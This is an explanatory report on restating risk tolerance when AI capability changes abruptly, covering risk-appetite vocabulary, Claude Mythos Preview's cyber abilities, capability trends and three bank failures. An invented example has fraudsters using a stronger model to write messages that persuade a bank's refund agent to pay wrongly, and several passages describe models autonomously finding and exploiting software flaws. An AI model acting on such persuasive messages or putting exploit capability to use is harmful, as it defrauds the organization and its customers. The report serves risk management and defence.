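# How organizations should restate their risk tolerance when AI capabilities change abruptly

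## Risk appetite, tolerance and limits

Boards state how much risk their organizations will accept in pursuit of their aims, and managers turn that statement into numerical limits that staff can check day to day. This practice is highly developed in banks because their supervisors require it. The limits rest on assumptions about the outside world, such as how fast a criminal can work or how often a computer system makes a mistake. When artificial intelligence (AI) improves abruptly, some of those assumptions can become false within a day, even while every measurement stays within its limit.

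Suppose a bank gives its engineers 30 days to repair a critical flaw in any system that faces the internet. (The bank and its figures are invented.) Its security staff chose 30 days because attackers had usually needed about 25 to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and the board accepted the remaining 5 days of exposure per flaw. On 7 April 2026 the bank met this limit on every system it owned. On the same day the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and built ways to exploit many of them the same way. If models of this kind cut the attackers' 25 days to one, each flaw would expose the bank for 29 days instead of 5,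 almost six times as long, but its monthly report would still show that it had met the 30-day limit.

That same Tuesday, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting about the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Attackers did not gain the model that day, because Anthropic withheld it from general release, but banks could now expect to have less time to repair flaws. Some limits on repair time were probably too long already. APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, reviewed large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025 and found that their timetables for repairing flaws did not consistently match the faster pace of attack.

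### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) supplied common definitions because FSB members had found that definitions differed between countries and even within a single bank.

*Risk capacity* is the most risk an organization can bear before it breaches its obligations or fails. It depends on capital and cash reserves and, under the FSB's definition, also on technical infrastructure, expertise and duties to customers. A jump in AI capability can therefore reduce capacity as well as raise risk. For example, a bank whose engineers cannot repair flaws any faster may be able to bear less risk, even if its capital is unchanged.

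*Risk appetite* is the amount and kinds of risk a board is willing to accept, within the organization's capacity, to reach its aims. The board records it in a risk appetite statement, which combines prose and numbers. *Risk limits* divide that appetite among business units and types of risk, as figures that managers may not exceed without approval. The *risk profile* is the risk the organization carries at a given time.

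The FSB's definitions of risk limits and risk profile both include the phrase "forward looking assumptions", so a risk profile is partly a forecast. The invented bank's profile rose on 7 April, although nobody had attacked it, because the 25 days in its forecast had become doubtful.

Supervisors and standard-setters disagree about what "tolerance" means. The FSB noted that authors use appetite, tolerance and limit with slightly different meanings, and kept only appetite and limits. In APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019), the tolerance for each material risk is the maximum level at which the institution is willing to operate, expressed as a limit. COSO, an American committee whose risk framework serves companies of every kind, defines tolerance as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective. By that definition, a call centre that aims to answer in 60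 seconds and accepts anything up to 90 has a tolerance, however much its wrong answers harm callers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, combines the terms; the book chapter *Risk Appetite* quotes its advice that boards approve a single "risk appetite and tolerance statement" for operational risk. In July 2026 Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of large banks about AI-enabled attacks. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), uses two names for the same thing, "risk tolerance frameworks" on the first page and "risk appetite frameworks" in the annex.

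From here on, *risk tolerance* means the measurable boundary that puts the appetite into practice for one kind of harm. This is close to APRA's usage, except that APRA expresses the tolerance itself as a limit. Here the limit is a separate operating figure, set below the tolerance so that managers have room to act before the bank reaches a boundary its board cares about. Keeping them separate also lets the bank check whether a problem lies in the tolerance or the limit.

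### From the board's statement to a daily limit

Suppose the same bank now lets an AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as produce text, answer customers and pay small refunds. This use is fairly ordinary, since APRA found that many of the institutions it supervises were already trying out or introducing AI in customer interaction, claims and loan applications. The figures below are again invented.

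| Term | At the invented bank | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A loss of £300 million in a year would take capital below the legal minimum | Nobody: resources and obligations fix it |
| Appetite | Small, quickly repaired mistakes are acceptable in return for faster service; operational losses of all kinds stay under £30 million a year | The board |
| Tolerance | Refunds paid in error cost at most £1 million a year | The board |
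| Limit | The agent pays at most 1,000 refunds a day without human approval, none above £100 | The chief risk officer, with the chief executive and finance chief |
| Profile | Expected loss of £730,000 a year | Nobody: risk staff estimate it |

A short calculation links the last three rows. At its limit, the agent pays out £100,000 a day. Tests before launch suggested that 2% of that money would go to people not entitled to it, which is £2,000 a day, or £730,000 a year. The remaining £270,000 of the £1 million annual tolerance covers mistakes by human clerks and the possibility that the tests understated the agent's error rate.

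The tolerance contains no mention of AI. It caps money lost through wrong refunds, whoever or whatever pays them. American guidance points the same way. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026 that calls AI "Super Intelligence", after a recent executive order. In it OCC (2026) told examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI, whose risks belong inside existing categories such as operational, compliance and credit risk. (The framework guides examiners and, as the law firm behind Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) pointed out, it does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.)

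APRA also calls its rules technology-neutral, yet it criticized institutions for treating AI as "just another technology" and overlooking, among other things, that a model's behaviour can change after launch. These positions are compatible because a board doesn't need a separate risk appetite for AI, but whoever calculates the limit needs to know a good deal about the particular agent. The 2% was based on that knowledge.

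The limit in the table restricts what the agent may do without a human. A bank could instead base a threshold on the kind of technology, what a system has shown it can do, or the harm that follows. The OCC gave a reason to look beyond sophistication when sorting AI systems by risk: a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

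### Recalibration and restatement

Some months later, fraudsters start using a stronger model to write messages that persuade the agent to pay. The share of wrong refunds rises from 2% to 10%. The agent is still within its limits of 1,000 refunds a day and £100 per refund, but the expected loss is now £10,000 a day, or £3.65 million a year, more than three and a half times what the board said it would tolerate. The bank has a *stale limit*, one still in force although the conditions that justified it no longer hold. The 2% appeared only in the calculation behind the limit, which a manager who checks refunds against the limit each evening has no reason to look at.

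The bank can cut the agent's allowance to 200 refunds a day, which restores the old expected loss of £2,000 (10% of £20,000). This is *recalibration*, which changes a limit or metric so that it again matches an unchanged tolerance. Alternatively, the board can decide that fast refunds are worth £4 million a year in fraud, or that even £1 million is too much after this episode. Either decision is a *restatement*, which changes the tolerance or appetite itself, or the terms in which the board wrote it.

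Under the FSB's principles, the board approves the risk appetite statement. The chief risk officer, working with the chief executive and the chief financial officer, sets and approves limits for business units, and the heads of those units monitor compliance. The principles do not use the word tolerance, so they do not specify who may change one. APRA's standard requires tolerances to be included in the risk appetite statement, which the board must approve. So the chief risk officer may cut a limit from 1,000 refunds to 200, but only the board may raise a tolerance from £1 million to £4 million.

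Recalibration can also raise a limit. The FSB wanted frameworks that adapt to changing business conditions, and it allowed a unit's limit to rise while the institution's overall appetite stays the same, for instance when another unit accepts a lower limit. The head of customer service at the invented bank could therefore ask for a higher limit if, say, the card business accepted a lower one. But if the trade takes refund losses above £1 million, it changes a tolerance, so the request has to go to the board.

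Recalibrating a limit is harder to distinguish from changing the tolerance when the technology improves. Suppose the bank buys a better model and the error rate drops to 0.5%. The bank could then allow 4,000 refunds a day at the same expected loss of £2,000, and the chief risk officer could approve that as a recalibration. But a fault that made every refund wrong for a day would now cost £400,000, up from £100,000, and three such days would exceed the £1 million annual tolerance. An annual tolerance does not specify how much the bank can accept losing in one day, so whether to accept the larger daily loss is a question for the board, even though the £1 million has not changed.

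In her letter, Buch asks banks to review their frameworks and update their metrics, tolerance thresholds and controls, including how often they patch software. A new patching schedule may need only recalibration, but a new tolerance threshold is a restatement. She expects the management body (roughly, the board) to direct and oversee the work. A bank's security department has no authority to restate risk tolerance, so the bank can't properly delegate the whole list to it.

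### Direct and indirect exposure

Buch asks banks to consider risk from their own use of advanced models and from "indirect exposure to them". *Direct exposure* is risk from an organization's own use of AI, such as the refund agent. *Indirect exposure* is risk from the use of AI by attackers, suppliers and others, and the 30-day repair limit is meant to contain some of it.

A bank controls its direct and indirect exposure to AI differently. It can withdraw its own agent's permission to pay refunds within hours. It cannot control a criminal's model, so its limits on indirect exposure have to govern its own defences: how quickly it repairs flaws, how soon it can restore a service, and how much it depends on any one supplier. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes three ways the most capable models endanger financial institutions: they leave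 less time to repair flaws, make a breach more likely, and increase dependence on outside providers. An outage or policy change at one provider can affect many firms and countries at once.

AI risk that comes through suppliers is harder to limit. In May 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly told firms to manage AI-related cyber risk in their supply chains, including the open-source software built into their networks. To do that, a firm has to know what software it depends on and where that software uses AI. APRA found that AI is increasingly embedded in ordinary software and developer tools, and that buyers often cannot see the underlying model or its training data. A bank may therefore have indirect exposure that it cannot identify and so cannot limit.

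One bank's limits also do not capture what happens when many banks fail together. A bank that tolerates four hours without its payment system has probably assumed that its customers can pay some other way in the meantime. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned the G20's finance ministers in August 2026 that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Bailey asked institutions to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at once.

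If a board forbade AI, the bank's direct exposure would fall to zero, but its indirect exposure would remain and could well grow, because the bank would also give up AI tools that find flaws before attackers do. A single loss can also involve both exposures. When fraudsters used a stronger model to deceive the refund agent, the new danger came from outside the bank, but the fraudsters could reach its money only through a permission the bank had granted.

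### Builders, users and the merely exposed

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Unlike a bank, the very few organizations that build one carry the risk that strangers will use their product to do harm. They alone also control who gets the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic used that control in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organizations, for defensive work.

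JPMorganChase was among the launch partners, which made it a user of the model as well as a possible target for similar models. As a user, it could decide which systems to let the model examine and what to do about the flaws it found. A small lender outside the project was exposed without being a user, and could adjust only its own defences and tolerance. An organization's position can change. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a tiered programme through which qualifying security professionals could apply for its most capable models, so a lender that was only exposed in April might have become a user by the winter.

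An organization's position also affects how early its board hears of a change. Anthropic had watched the model find flaws for some weeks before announcing anything, and many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. The small lender learned of the change on 7 April, when the general public did.

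## What counts as a discontinuous change in AI capability

People use the word "jump" for four different things that happen in AI.

A *trend break* is a departure from the path that a measure of capability had been following, as when scores have risen by a steady number of points a year and a new model scores well above that trend. A *threshold crossing* occurs when a measure passes the level at which a job becomes worth doing, or a crime worth attempting, even if the measure is rising at its usual pace. A *hidden build-up* is the discovery that a model can do something nobody had properly tested, so that an ability seems to appear in a day although it had existed for months. An *access shift* is a sharp fall in the price of an existing ability, or a sudden increase in the number of people who can use it.

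A board should care about a jump in capability as far as it changes what the organization could lose. Threshold crossings, hidden build-ups and access shifts can change this immediately, because they affect what attackers, or the organization's own systems, can do at an affordable price. A trend break mostly affects how soon the organization needs to review its limits. If capability starts to rise twice as fast, a limit that would have been good for two years may last for one.

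### How a steady gain crosses a threshold

Suppose a fraud takes 50 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failed step ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing the fraud (0.95^50). At 99% per step, the chance is about 61% (0.99^50). A four-percentage-point gain in reliability per step therefore makes the system almost eight times as likely to complete the whole task.

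| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Cost of one success, at £100 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | £1,300 |
| 96% | 13% | £770 |
| 97% | 22% | £460 |
| 98% | 36% | £275 |
| 99% | 61% | £165 |

If a successful fraud brings in £1,000 (an invented figure, like the £100), a criminal with the 95% system loses £300 for every success and probably won't attempt it. At 96% the same fraud earns £230, and at 99% it earns £835. Suppose reliability rises by one point every quarter. Plotted over time, it forms a straight line, but the bank's losses from this fraud begin within a single quarter and then keep growing. The board therefore has a reason to act even though reliability is still rising at the same rate.

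Real steps are not independent, because an early misreading can spoil everything after it, and a system that notices its own mistakes can go back and fix them. If somebody adds a checking program that catches and repairs four out of five errors, the system's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes the fraud 61% of the time, even though its developer has not changed the model.

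### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some tasks, including arithmetic with small numbers of digits, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved steeply. Researchers have argued about this pattern since the paper was published.

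Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, accuracy per digit compounds as the 50 steps do. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, the sudden rise became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They even made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

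Wei and colleagues had considered the metric explanation and thought it incomplete, since some tasks that only require picking the right category also showed jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality, even under metrics that give partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points and found that some runs learned a skill while others did not. The chance of learning it could change smoothly with size, even though a researcher who trained one model of each size would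 see a jump.

Metrics that give no partial credit are often the right ones for a board, because a thief who completes 49 steps out of 50 steals nothing. The loss therefore jumps even if the underlying skill improves gradually. But if reliability per step rises smoothly, someone can track it while success at the whole task is still close to zero, and estimate when the threshold will be reached.

### Breaks in the trend

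The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. A limit that stays safe until the best models score 12 points above today's would have lasted two years at the old pace, but would last a little over ten months at the new one.

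That change of pace is probably the best-documented trend break of recent years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. On three measures, the best fit was two separate lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training, so a bank can't assume that AI has improved as quickly at judging loan applications.

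The latest candidate for a discontinuous change is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the previous high of 169, according to an October issue (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at the usual rate.

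Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, projects a score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the line but still just inside the interval. Even if the trend has not changed, about one new record in twenty should land above the interval. Scores are also revised after publication. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October Epoch had it at 169. Since a score can shift by three points, a five-point jump at most suggests a discontinuous change.

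A record on the index also doesn't mean that a model has crossed any particular practical threshold. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. It estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Growth in this measure also sped up in 2024, but the size of the increase depends on the data and the method. Epoch AI found that growth accelerated by 40% in METR's measure from October 2024, and by 90% in Epoch's own index from April 2024.

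METR's estimates for individual models have become very uncertain. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. That range runs from most of a working day to more than two working weeks. METR explained that the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks. Anthropic had the same problem with its next model, which beat the top human thresholds on every task in a suite of automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to show what the model could not do.

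A board that waits for statisticians to confirm a trend break will wait a long time. Epoch published its comparison of the four measures in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models appeared.

### Abilities that nobody had seen

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, gives an example of a hidden build-up in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. One test involves making a piece of low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts) and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

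Anthropic equates a speedup of 200 times with eight hours of skilled human work, and 300 times with forty hours. By that measure, a change to the scaffold, the software around the model, took Opus 4.6 from just under a working day to more than a working week. Mythos Preview, a newer and much stronger model overall, reached 399 times with the standard scaffold, less than Opus 4.6 achieved on this task with the improved one.

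Testers can also miss an ability by stopping too early. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each simulated attack. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens, so the results are closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of its ability.

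Hidden build-ups are hard for boards to notice because capability can jump without a new model. The invented bank's list of AI systems would show the same supplier and version number before and after somebody found a better scaffold. If the bank reviews its limits only when it adopts a new model, this change would not trigger a review.

### Cheaper and wider access

An ability can also become more dangerous without improving, because more people can afford it. In the table of the 50-step fraud, a criminal with the 95% system spends £1,300 to earn £1,000. If the price of an attempt fell from £100 to £75, one success would cost £975, and the fraud would be profitable even though the system was no more reliable.

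Prices fall, and models often improve at the same time. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it came out in June 2026. In November, the more capable Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, widen access much further, since their developers cannot withdraw them. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues described, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering patches that had not yet reached users. Mantell and Stewart put GLM 5.3 at 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, below the 171 of the best closed models at the time, and judged that open-weight models were six to seven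 months behind.

This result should worry the hypothetical bank from the previous section more than most records do. Its board accepted 5 days of exposure per flaw, the gap between the 25 days attackers usually needed and the 30 the bank allows for repairs. A model that builds the attack for $1,000 could widen that gap for every attacker who can download it, even if the model is far less capable than the best ones.

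### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic suspected during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use an early version widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. Anthropic called the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws a "striking leap" over earlier models, and for that reason kept it to selected partners, whose terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. (The company said that its formal safety policy did not require this.)

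The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute. In one of its two kinds of test, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The Institute described the model's results on these tests as "continued improvement".

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, a substantial but not extraordinary gain over the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, the next best model. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

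This looks very much like a threshold crossing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would take about 96% reliability per step, and finishing six times in ten would take about 98%. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model finished six times in ten in May. It also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the doubling between April and May could be partly luck.

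Which threshold the model crossed also matters. The Institute gave the model access to the network at the start, used no defenders, and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but the Institute could not say the same of well-defended ones. A large bank might reasonably worry more about its smaller suppliers than about its own monitored network.

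It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview also broke a trend. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, using many internal tests, and compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a given date. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after that date, depending on which of three dates it used. The error bars were large, partly because few tests were hard enough for the new model, and the company did not know whether the faster pace would last. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research. In the first weeks, staff had claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind.

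The view that Mythos continued a trend is based on measurements of the whole industry. Anthropic compared only its own models, so its trend line could bend upwards merely because the company was catching up with a rival. Epoch AI's series for the general index omits Mythos Preview but includes Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's successor. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line stood at 162, so the Mythos family seems to have roughly followed the trend in general capability.

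A trend break is plausible in cybersecurity, though the evidence for a general break is weak. The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even the faster estimate, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump. Because the two models come from rival companies, the change is harder to attribute to one developer's methods.

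The hidden build-up is easier to date. The ability had existed in some form for at least six weeks before the announcement.

The access shift came later, in stages. In April Anthropic was doing what it could to prevent one, but it controlled only its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Mantell and Stewart put it at 162 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 157 for GPT-5.4, which came out in March. They warned that some of these scores come from only a few tests. A bank that was reassured by Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview had 16 days before a competitor released a model that scored three points lower.

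## How risk limits go out of date: three banking cases

Banks had trouble with outdated limits long before AI was the cause, and official inquiries later reconstructed what happened at three of them. At UBS, a credit rating stayed the same while the loans behind it got worse. At Lehman Brothers, managers raised a limit three times in a year as the firm outgrew it. At JPMorgan Chase, staff replaced the model that measured the risk, and the reported figure halved overnight. In each case, some of the figures senior people relied on made the bank's position look much better than it was.

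### UBS: the same rating on worse loans

In the years before 2007, UBS packaged American mortgage bonds into layered securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The bottom layer takes the first losses. Losses reach the top layer, known as *super senior*, only after wiping out everything beneath it, so rating agencies gave it their highest grade, AAA. The super senior layer paid too little interest to attract many outside investors, and UBS kept those layers of the CDOs it created. It also bought more from other banks, which supplied $20.8 billion of the $50 billion it held, according to its 2008 report to shareholders, excerpted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

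The top, or super senior, layer was safe against moderate losses, but slightly larger losses could ruin it. In an invented example, a CDO holds bonds that lose nothing until 10% of the money lent on the underlying mortgages is gone, and lose everything at 15%. The CDO's lower layers absorb losses of up to 40% of its value. If losses reach 12% on the mortgages behind every bond, each bond loses 40% of its value and the super senior layer loses nothing. If mortgage losses rise another 1.5 percentage points, to 13.5%, the bonds have lost 70% of their value and the super senior layer has lost half.

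The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, in *Subprime Crisis* (2008), confirmed the bank's own account of its losses and pointed out that an AAA rating on a super senior security did not mean the same as one on a government or corporate bond, because the layers underneath could erode suddenly. The rating agencies had not allowed for this either.

Meanwhile the mortgages were getting worse. UBS's own analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But the bank's risk systems lacked details about the loans, including the year they were made. Risk staff could see the rating, which was still AAA, much more easily than the quality of the underlying loans.

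UBS controlled its trading risk mainly through stress tests and *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. If a bank has a one-day VaR of £10 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

Banks usually estimate VaR from past price movements, so a security whose price has barely moved adds almost nothing to it. UBS's trading desk bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses on many of its super senior positions, then treated those positions as fully hedged. According to Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS*, the bank based this on five years of data in which the prices of such securities had moved little. Risk reports showed positions after hedging, so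 these positions disappeared from them.

Even if UBS had bought 4% protection on the whole $50 billion, that protection would have covered only $2 billion of losses. The bank wrote down about $21.7 billion on its super senior holdings, about half of its $42.8 billion of write-downs in 2007 and the first half of 2008.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS's directors kept a conservative risk appetite from 2004 until August 2007, and that the bank repeatedly turned down requests for higher limits. After bad experiences with Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS strictly preferred securities it could sell easily to loans it could not. That preference probably made the super senior holdings look more attractive, because everyone involved believed the bank could sell them at short notice.

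A trigger for board review based on VaR would have been useless, because UBS treated these holdings as adding nothing to VaR. A trigger based on face value, the dollar amount of securities held, would have been more likely to work. UBS had no ceiling on that amount for most business lines, and the Swiss regulator thought a ceiling would have offset the weakness in the risk measures. In mid-2007 the bank was preparing an approval process for the thinly hedged trades, and this process might have led to a ceiling, but the bank abandoned the work when the market collapsed.

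Before the crisis, a group risk committee at UBS was studying subprime losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, the bank's internal hedge fund, when internal auditors mentioned that the layers protecting a super senior security could erode quickly. The committee asked for a detailed analysis of whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but received the results only after the crisis had begun. The investment bank kept adding to its super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007. A deadline for the analysis, or a freeze on new purchases until it was finished, would have helped more than another warning.

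The warnings UBS did receive were also less clear than they look now. Its mortgage analysts published plenty of evidence that subprime loans were deteriorating, but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them.

### Lehman Brothers: a limit that grew with the exposure

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, had traditionally bought mortgages and loans to sell them on. In 2006 it decided to keep more of them as investments, a change its staff described as going from the "moving" business to the "storage" business. By one measure, its holdings of less liquid assets doubled from $86.9 billion at the end of its 2006 financial year to $174.6 billion fifteen months later.

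Lehman's main control on this growth was its "risk appetite limit". The firm estimated how much it could lose from market movements, defaults and one-off events while still earning a minimum profit, and it compared its actual risk with the limit every day. In this report's terms, the limit was closer to a tolerance, because it was a measurable boundary for the whole firm. Lehman told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that senior management and the board set the limit, and that it "could not be exceeded under any circumstances".

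According to the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), Lehman raised its risk appetite limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion, an increase of 74%. The firm had planned for slower growth. In March 2006 David Goldfarb, an executive responsible for both the firm's own investments and its risk, presented a strategy under which the risk appetite would rise by 15% a year. At that rate, the $2.3 billion limit would have reached about $2.65 billion after one year.

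Lehman made one of the increases to accommodate a single deal. In May 2007 it committed to buying into Archstone, a large American property company, and the commitment included $2.3 billion of equity that Lehman hoped to resell quickly. Managers left this stake out of the daily risk calculation until August. If they had counted it promptly, they would have seen that the firm was over its limit.

According to Valukas (2010), in his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Lehman knew before it signed the Archstone deal that the deal would take the firm over the risk limit then in force. In October 2007 the SEC's staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit it had only recently raised. They asked whether managers had reported the breach to the right people inside the firm, and did nothing else. Lehman resolved the breach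 at the end of the year by raising the limit again.

Lehman treated its narrower limits in much the same way. In late 2006 managers decided not to enforce a cap on the size of single deals, because the firm had lost profitable business because of it. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals above the cap. That summer, when executives began to worry about paying for everything they had promised, Ian Lowitt, a senior officer, wrote that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

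Lehman's monthly stress tests estimated what it would lose in various market disasters, but they left out commercial property, private equity and, for a time, its commitments to lend to heavily indebted companies. When staff experimented in 2008 with adding the missing assets, tests that had shown losses below $4 billion in every scenario showed losses of $9.4 billion in one and $13.4 billion in another.

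This omission resembles a stale limit more than any other part of the Lehman case does. The SEC knew that the tests excluded positions Lehman did not trade. That exclusion does limited harm at a firm that buys assets mainly to resell them. But when Lehman began to keep the assets it bought, the unchanged tests left out a large part of its risk, perhaps most of it.

Lehman's officers told the board more than once that the firm was taking more risk to grow, and eventually that it had exceeded its risk limit. They did not fully explain how large the breaches were, how long they lasted or what the stress tests left out. According to The Economist (2010), directors did not know for several months in 2007 that Lehman had breached the limit.

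A trigger that obliged the board to act on every breach would therefore have worked late, because managers left Archstone out of the official figure from May to August, which made it too low. A trigger tied to the commitment itself, such as any single deal above a certain size, would have alerted the board in May. That still might not have changed anything, since directors told Valukas they would have liked more information about significant and lasting problems of this kind but would not necessarily have acted on it.

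### JPMorgan Chase: a new model for the same portfolio

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 2012 the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations led the main public inquiry, and staff from both parties worked on its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

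In January 2012 the office was over its VaR limit. Its analysts had concluded that the existing VaR model overstated the risk, and the bank switched to another. Measured risk fell by 50% overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report.

Halving a risk estimate has the same effect as doubling the limit. Suppose the limit is £100 million and the old model estimates the portfolio's risk at £120 million, a breach of 20%. A new model that halves the estimate puts the same portfolio at £60 million. Traders can now increase the same positions by two-thirds before they reach the limit, and the old model would have put that larger portfolio at £200 million. A committee that watches only for changes to the limit will miss this, because the limit is still £100 million.

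The change of model was part of a wider pattern. Staff routinely reported breaches to the bank's management, risk staff and traders. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) reproduces the subcommittee's finding that people largely ignored these breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Traders, analysts and even risk staff often attacked the accuracy of the measures and proposed changes that would lower the results.

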